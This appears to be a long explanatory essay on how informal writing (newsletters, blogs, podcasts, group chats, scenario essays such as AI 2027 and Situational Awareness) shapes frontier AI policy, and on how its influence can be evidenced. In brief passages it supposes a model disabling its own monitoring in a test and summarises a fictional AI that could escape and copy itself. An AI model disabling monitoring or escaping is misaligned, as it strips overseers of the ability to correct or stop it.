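# How newsletters, blogs, forum essays and social media threads shape frontier AI policy

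## What counts as informal writing, and how its influence on policy can be shown

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Governments in the US, the UK and the EU are working out rules for it, and the officials involved read a lot of informal writing, meaning newsletters, blog posts, forum essays and social media threads that didn't go through a journal, a ministry or a newspaper. Much of this writing comes from people who work on AI or used to. It often discusses alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend; loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions; and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

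Traces of such writing appear in speeches, bills and appointments, but it is harder to tell how much the writing changed policy. A legislator may praise an essay that did not change her vote, and a civil servant may use a number from a blog post without crediting it. Political scientists have had the same problem measuring the influence of lobbyists since at least the 1950s, and most of the useful methods come from their work.

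### Informal writing and the formal routes

Informal writing is text that an author publishes without peer review, without an editor's commission and outside any official consultation. It includes newsletters, blog posts, forum essays, self-published web essays, open letters and social media threads. "Informal" refers to how a text is published, not to its quality. *AI 2027* is a long, detailed scenario essay that forecasts, step by step, how AI and the response to it might develop. It is still informal, because its authors published it on their own website.

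Formal routes into policy have a gatekeeper or at least leave a record. A department that opens a consultation invites responses by a deadline and usually publishes them or a summary. A ministry that commissions a report chooses the author. Journals send papers to referees, and parliamentary committees invite witnesses and print their testimony. In the US, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register. A post can reach a minister's phone within an hour of its author finishing it, without any of these steps, and nobody in government has to record that it arrived.

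Think tank reports fall somewhere between informal and formal writing, and officials cite them heavily. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026), a study of the policy documents that American governments cite, found that think tanks were the top source of science-based policy information in 13 of 17 issue areas. So an idea that starts on a blog and then appears in a think tank report may well enter the official record under the think tank's name.

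Some cases are borderline. An AI developer's blog is technically informal, because no referee or outside editor reviews it. But the developer also employs lobbyists and meets ministers, so the influence its posts seem to have may come more from lobbying and meetings. A newspaper opinion essay does not count as informal, because an editor accepted it, but a version its author published earlier in a newsletter does. Preprints, which are research papers posted before peer review, belong with journal articles because researchers write them for referees and readers treat them as formal research. A blogger who submits a post as a consultation response has used both an informal and a formal route, and only the response leaves an official record.

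### The stages of a decision

Agenda-setting is the stage at which officials come to treat an issue as one that government must deal with. They then choose among options, such as a licence, a reporting duty, a voluntary code or no action. Lawyers and officials draft the text and fix its definitions, thresholds and dates. Adoption is the vote or signature that puts it into force. Real decisions skip or repeat stages, but the division is useful because a text can matter at one stage and be irrelevant at another. For example, an essay that alarms a minister may put an issue on the agenda without containing anything a drafter could use, while a post on how to define a "model" may help drafters without drawing officials' attention to the issue.

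Many issues reach the agenda and go no further. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) reviews work by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that divides the process into an agenda window, in which advocates join a problem to a proposal, and a later decision window, in which politicians try to get the proposal adopted. An observer who watches only the second window can miss earlier influence. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) imagines a researcher who sees a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, when they had shaped the proposal before the European Commission approved it.

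Who makes these decisions varies by jurisdiction. In the US, Congress passes federal statutes, the president directs the executive branch by order, and agencies write the detailed rules, such as the Commerce Department's export controls on AI chips. State legislatures, including California's and New York's, also pass AI laws. In the UK, ministers set policy, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and new legal duties on developers generally require an Act of Parliament. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) amend and adopt them, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

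### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known account of why a measure passes when it does is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He based it on interviews with more than 240 people in federal policymaking, mostly in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently, rejecting the idea that a government notices a problem, commissions solutions and picks the best. In the problem stream, attention moves abruptly from one problem to the next, often after a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals over years. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and changes in the national mood.

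A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a measure can pass. Most windows close unused, and because attention shifts faster than anyone can design a law, the proposal generally has to exist beforehand. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes a long "softening" of ideas, in which specialists revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. In Kingdon's phrase, advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the people who do this well policy entrepreneurs and likened them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes the comparison to mean that their surroundings matter more than their own efforts.

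Suppose an essay appears a week before a decision. If Kingdon is right, the proposal was probably circulating long before and is unlikely to have originated in the essay. The essay may have appeared that week because the policy window was open, since writers notice the same scandal or election that legislators do and publish when they expect an audience. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many participants rush to get involved once a major bill looks likely to pass, so anyone looking for a text published just before a big decision on AI will find several.

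The essay may still have mattered. A policy window requires attention and a push as well as a proposal, and an essay can supply those in days. Softening also may not always take years. Signé notes that proposals can now gain ground in social media communities before experts agree on them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied talk about AI among the American public and policymakers. In Signé's summary, public attention on social media led congressional attention when people were discussing the economics of AI, but not when they were discussing its ethics.

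Later scholars have applied the framework outside the US. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg say that political parties matter more in parliamentary systems, and that party policy experts can be important among the specialists who work on proposals. A British essayist might therefore achieve more by persuading one such expert than by attracting a large readership.

Kingdon saw little point in looking for the origin of an idea, since every source has a source of its own and the search leads to "infinite regress". Mucciaroni reasonably objects that if this were so, nobody could write history. His other objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the framework as proof. He finds it hard to imagine an issue reaching the agenda when nobody in power thought it a problem or when the politics were against it, which means that an analyst can fit a policy window to any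 decision after the fact. Kingdon's framework is therefore useful for identifying rival explanations but of little help in choosing between them.

### Three grades of evidence

Stated influence is evidence in which a decision-maker says that they read a text or that it mattered. It is the most direct kind of evidence, but it is easy to fake. An official may name an essay to seem well read or to please its admirers. Another may hide a blog's influence because a blog is a weak authority to cite for a law. Dür, writing about lobbyists, points out that interviewees overstate and understate influence for their own reasons, and that people remember unrelated events as a connected story. Even a candid official knows only that she read the essay, and has no special insight into what she would have done without it.

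A documentary trace is evidence in an official record: a citation, a disclosed source, or wording taken from the text. A citation is weak evidence of influence because officials often add references to support a position they already hold. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an earlier study of transport injury compensation policy in Victoria, Australia, in which every reference served to support the policy. A missing citation does not rule out influence either. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found that only 7.4 percent of government documents in a large index of policy documents cited any other policy document, compared with 38 percent of think tank documents. Shared wording is better evidence than a citation if the phrase is unusual, but the post and the law may both have taken it from another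 source.

Timing evidence shows only that the decision came after the text. It does not rule out other causes, and decisions about frontier AI usually have several possible ones, such as a company's lobbying, a donor's money or an incident in the news.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on what else could have produced it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence about single cases into four types on this basis. A "straw in the wind" makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. A "hoop" is a test that a true claim must pass but a false one may pass too. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim, though its absence does not refute it. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but Collier concedes that single tests this strong are rare. Publication before the decision is a hoop, because an essay cannot have caused an earlier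 decision unless its author had already shared drafts. An official's compliment is generally a straw in the wind, while distinctive wording can be a smoking gun.

Mahoney, in an article on the same tests, says the analyst must establish that the first event happened, that the later outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. With posts and bills, the first two are easy to establish because both carry dates. The third is hard because it depends on a counterfactual, the decision officials would have made if nobody had published the text. The answer is seldom a plain yes or no, since without the essay a bill might have come six months later or with a weaker clause.

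Experiments come closest to showing what policymakers would have done without a piece of writing. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports one on AI policy, in which researchers working with a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the US. The emails contained a story, expert information or only background on the organisation, and the researchers compared the responses. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*) summarise their research on state legislators and report that narratives persuaded as well as expert information did. This finding concerns legislators' engagement, which is a long way short of what they enact. Nor can a famous essay be tested this way, because nobody can publish it to only half of Congress.

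One way to assess influence without an experiment is to compare what a writer asked for with what the government did. Dür thinks this probably overstates influence, since officials may already have wanted the same thing. Tracing the steps from text to decision understates it, because an analyst who cannot find evidence of a step, such as an email, may conclude that there was no influence. He recommends using both methods and warns that their results may disagree.

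### An invented example: the post and the bill

Imagine that on 3 March a former AI researcher publishes a newsletter post proposing that developers tell the government within five days whenever a model disables its own monitoring during a test. Two million people see it. On 17 March a US senator introduces a bill with a five-day reporting duty, and the post's admirers credit the post.

AI bills are frequent enough that one could easily follow a post by coincidence. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes a scan of the 82,967 bills in the 114th to 119th Congresses, a period that began in January 2015. The scan found 558 with AI in their titles, or nearly one a week. If these had arrived at random and at a steady rate, a two-week period would have about a five in six chance of containing at least one. An AI bill that appears within two weeks of a post is therefore almost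 no evidence that the post influenced it. The five-day limit is stronger evidence because few bills would contain it by chance, and four kinds of record could establish where it came from.

| Record | Points to the post | Points to coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier drafts | February's draft allows thirty days; the draft of 10 March allows five | February's draft already allows five days |
| Emails | An aide sends the post to the drafting lawyer and asks for a clause like it | Aides settle the clause in January and mention the post only once the text is final |
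| Cosponsor dates | The senator introduces the bill alone, and others join over the following months | Six senators from both parties sign on the first day, after weeks of negotiation |
| The author's meetings | The office first contacts the author on 5 March | The author met the senator's aides in January and knew that a bill was coming |

The drafts matter most. If February's version already has the five-day limit, the claim that the post produced it fails a hoop test, even if the senator praised the post. The aide's email would be a smoking gun. Cosponsor dates are only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since a senator can introduce a bill alone for many reasons, but they are the only item in the table that Congress routinely publishes. Drafts and emails mostly stay private, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. An outsider would normally have the two dates and the cosponsor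 list, and should grade the case as timing evidence until an aide talks or a document comes out.

The January meeting is harder to interpret than the table suggests. Perhaps the author heard about the bill there and wrote the post to support it. Or perhaps the author proposed the five-day limit at the meeting, in which case that conversation influenced the bill and the post added only publicity. The post and the bill may also have a common cause. If a model had disabled its monitoring in a widely reported test on 1 March, the author and the senator would both have had reason to act independently.

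The records could also show partial influence. Suppose February's draft contains a thirty-day duty, and in the email of 5 March the aide asks the lawyer to shorten the period to match the post. Then the post changed one number in a bill that the senator was going to introduce regardless. That number may never bind anyone, since 14 of the 558 bills in the scan became law.

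## How posts reach officials, and whether reading them changes decisions

A post can change a clause in a bill only if its argument reaches someone who works on the bill. An aide may subscribe to the newsletter, receive it from a colleague or read a news article that repeats its argument. The author may also discuss it on a podcast, share it in a private group chat or visit the office to explain it. These routes leave different records. A newspaper article is public and dated, a forwarded email is held by its sender and recipient, and a group chat message may be set to disappear after 30 seconds.

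### Newsletters in officials' inboxes

The evidence that officials subscribe to AI newsletters comes mainly from the people who publish them. One example is ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Its page for advertisers lists White House leaders, officials at every relevant US agency and senior congressional staff among its readers, with the claim that they "quite literally write the policies" on China. The page names none of them, and its only figure is "thousands of senior government officials and business leaders".

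The claim is plausible, because people at that level know the podcast. ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* lists Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, among the show's 2025 guests. But he had left government by then, and giving an interview does not show that he subscribes. ChinaTalk's past funders include Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how the US government treats Chinese AI and can make its case to officials directly.

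Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, began as a private weekly summary that its founder, Shakeel Hashim, sent to hundreds of people for a year before opening it to the public in 2024. Transformer describes some of those early readers as among the most powerful people in government. Its job advertisement, *We're hiring a policy reporter*, mentions senior US and UK officials among the subscribers. Neither description names anyone. Transformer now has a four-person newsroom and works with freelance reporters, so it is no longer strictly informal writing, though Hashim's private summary was.

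Jack Clark has written Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research, since 2016. Newsletter Directory's *Import AI* describes it as widely read by policy professionals but gives no figures. Clark led policy at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, so officials may hear his views in a meeting before they read them in the newsletter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds no such position, writes long digests of AI news. He draws on about 500 X accounts, as well as blogs and news sites, so that readers don't have to follow them all. About half of his subscribers came through recommendations on other newsletters.

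For ChinaTalk and Transformer there are audience figures, which the publishers supplied. ChinaTalk also collected figures for several think tanks.

| Publication | Audience | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk newsletter | 65,000 subscribers | End of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk podcast | 10,000 to 15,000 listens per episode | End of 2025 |
| Transformer | More than 11,000 subscribers | April 2026 |
| Newsletter of SCSP, a think tank on technology and security | 35,000 subscribers | End of 2025 |
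| Email lists of the Council on Foreign Relations, the Atlantic Council and Brookings | About 200,000 subscribers each | Annual reports available at the end of 2025 |

ChinaTalk's newsletter is large for its field, and Schneider runs it on a much smaller budget than the think tanks have. But subscriber totals include students, investors and people who never open the emails. Some of the growth also comes from advertising. In April 2026, Transformer sought a head of audience whose duties included managing its paid LinkedIn campaigns, with a target of 20,000 subscribers by the end of the year. A writer who wants to change an export control rule needs perhaps a few dozen particular readers, and the total doesn't show whether they subscribe.

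Forwarding is even harder to observe. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, describes how its daily newsletter began in *Your day in AI policy starts here*. Staff built a prototype research tool and emailed its results to friends each morning, and the emails spread until the group turned them into a publication. The group is the only source for this account. The evidence for newspaper opinion essays is slightly better. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) cites earlier work by Sommer and Maycroft reporting that lawmakers routinely circulate such essays to colleagues during legislative debates. Aides may well do the same with newsletters, which are even easier to forward.

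### Why a few blogs came to matter

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Daniel Drezner developed the standard account of blog influence long before AI newsletters existed. They posted a draft online in 2004 and published the final paper in 2008. They were trying to explain why blogs seemed to affect national politics even though most had almost no readers.

*The Power and Politics of Blogs* (Farrell and Drezner, 2008) explains blogs' political influence by two facts. Readership is very unequal, and journalists and other political elites read blogs more than most people do. Suppose an obscure blogger spots an error in a government report. A somewhat larger blog links to the post, then a larger one links to that, until one of the few most-read blogs picks it up. A reporter who reads only those few blogs now sees the error, although she has never heard of the person who found it.

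The reporter may also adopt the blogger's way of describing the issue. *Blog paper* (2004), Farrell's summary of the draft on Crooked Timber, says that blogs matter largely because they affect mainstream media and create "focal points" and "frames". A focal point is something people pay attention to because they expect others to. A frame is a description that makes some responses seem more natural than others. For example, if a newsletter writer calls selling AI chips to China an arms sale, a ban seems more natural than a tariff.

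The draft also disputed how unequally links were spread across blogs. Clay Shirky and others had argued that links across all blogs follow a power law, in which the share of blogs with more than *x* links is proportional to *x*^(−*a*) for some constant *a*. Every tenfold increase in links then cuts the share of blogs by the same factor. Farrell and Drezner found that links to political blogs instead follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of links forms a bell curve. Suppose the median blog has 10 links and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Then about 16 percent of blogs have more than 100 links, 2.3 percent more than 1,000 and 0.13 percent more than 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 links cuts the share sevenfold, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it about seventeenfold, so giant blogs are rarer than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict.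 The argument about journalists depends only on a few blogs getting most of the links, which happens under either distribution.

Much of this account fits AI newsletters. Mowshowitz sifts hundreds of sources on AI so that others can read one, as the top political blogs did for politics. Journalists subscribe too. ChinaTalk says it has more than 200 active subscribers at the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Reporters who received the AI Policy Institute's newsletter wrote back to thank the group, one for "finding a lot of stuff that wasn't on my radar". Transformer lists the New York Times, the Guardian, Politico and Axios among the outlets that have cited its work. The citations are the strongest evidence here because anyone can check them.

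The inequality is harder to confirm now than it was in 2004. Farrell and Drezner could count links because links are public, but only publishers can see who subscribes to an email newsletter. The few published totals are not enough to show how subscribers are distributed across newsletters, though the distribution is probably heavily skewed.

Newsletters can now bypass the press. In Farrell and Drezner's account, blogs reached politicians largely through the media, but ChinaTalk and Transformer both present themselves as publications that officials read directly. Schneider argues that a good newsletter can now earn its author more credibility in Washington than a job at a well-known think tank, though he runs ChinaTalk and so has an obvious interest in believing this.

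Established organisations have taken up the same format. *policy.ai* (Friedland) summarises AI and security policy each month for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *AI+ Government* (Gold and Curi, 2025) is a weekly Axios newsletter on how governments regulate and use AI, and its first issue took six minutes to read. An official might therefore read a blogger's argument in an Axios email, the route Farrell and Drezner describe, or in the blogger's own email, and may not remember later which it was.

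### Podcasts, group chats and briefings

Four technology investors host *All-In*, a podcast with unusually close ties to the Trump administration. One host, David Sacks, was Trump's AI czar for the first year of the second term and now co-chairs the president's science council. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks still has direct access to the president. Another host, David Friedberg, sits on the same council, as does the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. As of September 2026, people in Washington were mentioning a third host, Chamath Palihapitiya, as a possible next AI czar.

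The appointments are public record, and the White House does not dispute the access. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has helped the US widen its lead. This access does not establish that the podcast itself affects policy. Basu describes one decision that the circle seems to have influenced. In spring 2026 the White House considered reviewing frontier models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. Trump weakened the plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long and could let China catch up. The influence came from advisers and companies making their case to the president, and it would probably have been much the same if Sacks had never hosted a podcast. Sacks has also backed an operation worth more than $100 million to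 support Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections, which gives politicians another reason to listen to him.

The timing of a second case suggests that the podcast may have influenced Trump. In September 2026, after warnings from the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had spread through Washington, the hosts spent much of an episode presenting the reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* summit, and told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a hoax. Trump may have got this view from the hosts, but he had favoured rapid AI development since the start of his term, and Huang and others had reason to tell him the same thing.

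Some of the same people also talk in private. *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025), by the editor of Semafor, describes a network of Signal and WhatsApp groups around Andreessen, based on conversations with about 20 participants. The network grew partly out of "It's Time to Build", a public essay from April 2020 in which Andreessen called for a revival of American industry. People discussed the essay on the audio app Clubhouse, and Andreessen and Sriram Krishnan, who later became a partner at his firm, wanted a more lasting place for such conversations. Krishnan started a WhatsApp group with about a dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley and then dozens more groups, including some on AI. By the time Smith wrote about them, Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI.

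The best-documented fact about the groups is who was in them. One member showed Smith recent messages from Chatham House, a Signal group of about 300 people. In mid-April 2025 Sacks, then the AI czar, complained that the group had become worthless and asked its founder to start another "with just smart people". A serving official was therefore reading and posting in a private chat with investors, journalists and academics. Most older messages no longer exist because participants set them to disappear. Participants told Smith that the chats helped form the alliance between Silicon Valley and the American right, but members of an exclusive group have some reason to think it important. Smith does not trace any particular AI rule to a chat.

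The chats make it harder to judge influence from public writing. Smith says their influence reaches the public through X, Substack and podcasts. The writer Thomas Chatterton Williams, a former member of one group, told him that outsiders would think everyone was "arriving at conclusions independently" when a small set of people had been talking to each other. If five newsletters make the same argument in a week because their writers got it from one conversation, an official may mistake it for a consensus, and an analyst may count five sources. The problem occurs across party lines. In the late 2000s several hundred people, many of them left-leaning journalists, belonged to JournoList, an email group that closed after a leak in 2010. Smith, who was a member, now thinks its critics were partly right that such groups encourage conformity.

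Authors can also brief officials in person. UK ministers and European commissioners publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. These lists give the date and subject of some briefings, but rarely record what anyone said. A few writers, such as Dean Ball, have taken government jobs.

### Experiments on judges, policy professionals and mayors

The experiment described earlier, with emails to state legislative offices, measured only whether the offices engaged. Three other randomised experiments come closer to measuring decisions, though none involved AI newsletters or officials who work on AI.

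*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Wikipedia affects judges. Law students and staff at Maynooth University in Ireland wrote articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired decisions from the same year and area of law that judges had cited about equally often. They randomly chose one article from each pair to post on Wikipedia and kept the other private. Most of the 77 posted articles went up in May 2020, and the researchers counted citations until the end of that year.

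Before the experiment, judges cited the average case 0.52 times a month. Posting an article added 0.12 citations, an increase of 23 percent. An effect that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the overall result is suggestive at best. The result was much clearer in the High Court, where articles added 0.129 citations a month to an average of 0.193, an increase of about 66 percent. An effect that large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand. The experiment found no effect in the two higher courts.

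Thompson and colleagues suspect that time pressure explains the difference. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, and the higher courts had one for every 26. They also found wording from the posted articles in judgments, which suggests that somebody was using the text itself, not just following its links to the original ruling. That person may have been a judge, an assistant or a lawyer whose brief the judge relied on. Some judges objected to the finding after a preprint came out in 2022, and the researchers published a reply, according to Maynooth University's *Colleagues reject judicial criticism* (2025).

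This is the best evidence that freely available text by unknown authors can enter official documents without anyone citing it. Legislative aides are also short of time, and wording from a clear post on how to define a frontier model might enter a draft in the same way. But the researchers measured citations and wording, and a judge can cite a different precedent and still reach the same verdict. The effect on AI policy may also differ in size. Fewer than ten Wikipedia articles on Irish cases existed beforehand, so each new one had little competition, whereas an aide who works on AI has more newsletters than she can read. Wikipedia articles are also meant to be neutral summaries, while many posts on AI policy argue for a position.

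Coppock and colleagues tested directly whether opinion essays persuade people who work in or around policy. They emailed survey invitations to 32,498 such people, including congressional staff, state policymakers, journalists, think tank scholars and financiers. They randomly assigned each participant to first read one of four real opinion essays or none. The essays took libertarian positions on rail funding, a flat tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street. The *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* put the number of participants at 2,181, or about 7 percent of those invited.

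Three of the four essays moved opinion on their topic's main question by 0.41 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The fourth, on veterans, had no measurable effect on its main question. On broader scales that combined several questions, the average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. The same four essays had about twice that effect in a parallel study of the general public. Roughly half of the initial effect remained after ten days.

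So people who follow policy for a living can change their minds after reading one essay. The effect is probably smaller for a busy official, because these participants had volunteered to take a survey and received an essay with no reply beside it. The essays also carried the mastheads of newspapers and magazines such as the Wall Street Journal, which a self-published post lacks. But the effect could be larger for AI policy, because many people in Washington settled their views on taxes years ago, and fewer have settled views on, say, how to test a frontier model. The study also has a possible conflict of interest, since two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, whose scholars wrote or co-wrote three of the four essays. Cato allowed the researchers to publish whatever they found.

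The third experiment tracked what officials later did. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities at a convention for mayors. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The speaker presented studies showing that such letters work, and attendees took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters.

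"How Research Affects Policy" reports an experiment in which Brazilian mayors were invited to a session about research showing that reminder letters increase tax compliance. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. But only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so if the invitation alone changed nothing, the average effect per invitation was about four points. A newsletter's average effect per subscriber is reduced in the same way, because a post can directly persuade only the subscribers who open it.

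In a companion experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up an average of about $36 worth of lottery tickets to see them. Most then revised their estimates of how well a programme would work, giving more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

The finding is hard to apply to AI policy, mainly because reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and within a mayor's own power to adopt, while a duty to report AI incidents needs a legislature, and companies will lobby over the wording. The finding probably applies best to small choices that one official can make alone, such as adding a test to an agency's evaluation plan. But the mayors heard about the letters from an organisation they trusted and researchers at well-known universities, and Hjort and colleagues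 caution that officials may respond differently to think tanks or the media. They also cannot rule out that a recommendation with no studies behind it would have worked just as well.

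## Scenario essays: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are two of the most widely read pieces of informal writing on frontier AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is 165 pages long. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is about 50 pages long, with several technical supplements. Both are far longer than the newspaper essays that changed policy professionals' minds in Coppock and colleagues' experiment. They predict that AI will surpass people within a few years and describe a contest with China, and people close to the White House read both.

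### How a scenario essay works on a reader

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the theft of a frontier model by a foreign state, where an ordinary policy paper might warn that it could happen. The theft takes place early one morning in February 2027, when a monitoring program detects an odd transfer of data, and an official who reads this can work out which job she will hold that month. The leading AI company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional, but the Pentagon and the National Security Council appear under their own names. A real staffer can easily imagine writing the memo that a staffer in the scenario drafts for the president, with options that run from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain.

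AI 2027 splits into two endings at a decision in October 2027. One choice leads to human extinction and the other to survival. This structure implies a policy argument, and it also makes that decision look more important than the many that came before it.

AI 2027 puts most of its forecasting in supplements and fold-out boxes, on questions such as when AI will automate coding and what goals it might have. Specialists can check the reasoning there, but a busy reader can finish the story, remember the year 2027 and never see how uncertain the authors were about it.

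Detail also makes a forecast less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, because it is easier to imagine. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, acknowledged the trade-off in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were worth having even if each one was unlikely.

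### The argument of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He therefore had a financial interest in his predictions coming true.

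In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power used in training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms add about as much again by getting more out of the same chips. Together they make training about ten times more effective each year, or 10,000 times over four years. He also counts a gain from "unhobbling", his term for giving a chatbot the tools and working methods of an agent.

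In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size would produce models that could do an AI researcher's job, and he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". This conclusion could be wrong even if his estimate of computing power is right, because school ages are an analogy and nobody knows whether the same multiple of computing power would produce an equal jump again. Two months after the essay was published, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

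The rest of the essay depends on that date. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do AI research, companies can run millions of copies and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, which leads to superintelligence. He expects the first country to get there to gain a decisive military advantage. He says American labs are so badly secured that they are in effect handing their secrets to China, and he considers alignment unsolved but solvable. He concludes that the free world has to win, that no start-up can manage superintelligence, and that the US government will be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

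Dubach later checked the forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security clampdown, but the government loosened export controls and backed commercial deals. Research on deceptive behaviour by AI models has also weakened his optimism about alignment. This record is a problem for officials who read the essay for policy advice, because that advice rests on the less convincing forecasts.

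### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress each year, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

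Some people in AI safety immediately blamed Aschenbrenner. The recommendation came 24 weeks after his essay and resembled its final chapters. The essay had also reached readers well outside Silicon Valley, including Ivanka Trump, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117*. But she had no role on the Commission, and its members had other reasons to favour such a programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the US needed to be the "first mover", and mentioned the space race and the Apollo programme. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

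The wording is weak evidence that a commissioner took the idea from the essay. Writers had compared AI to the Manhattan Project for years, so the phrase is not distinctive in the way that the invented senator's five-day limit was. The proposals also differ, since Aschenbrenner wanted the government to move research to secure sites and take alignment seriously before building superintelligence, whereas the Commission's recommendation dealt with money, contracts and supplies and left out those precautions.

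The link therefore rests on timing. The Commission's 793-page report does little to show where the idea came from, because it hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation and gives no real evidence that China was racing to build it.

### AI 2027: authors, method and plot

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. His collaborators included Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style.

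The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would most likely come next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, which the scenario measures with an "AI R&D progress multiplier." A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

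| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public after finding that it could survive and copy itself if it escaped | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best human engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
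| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any human | 50 |

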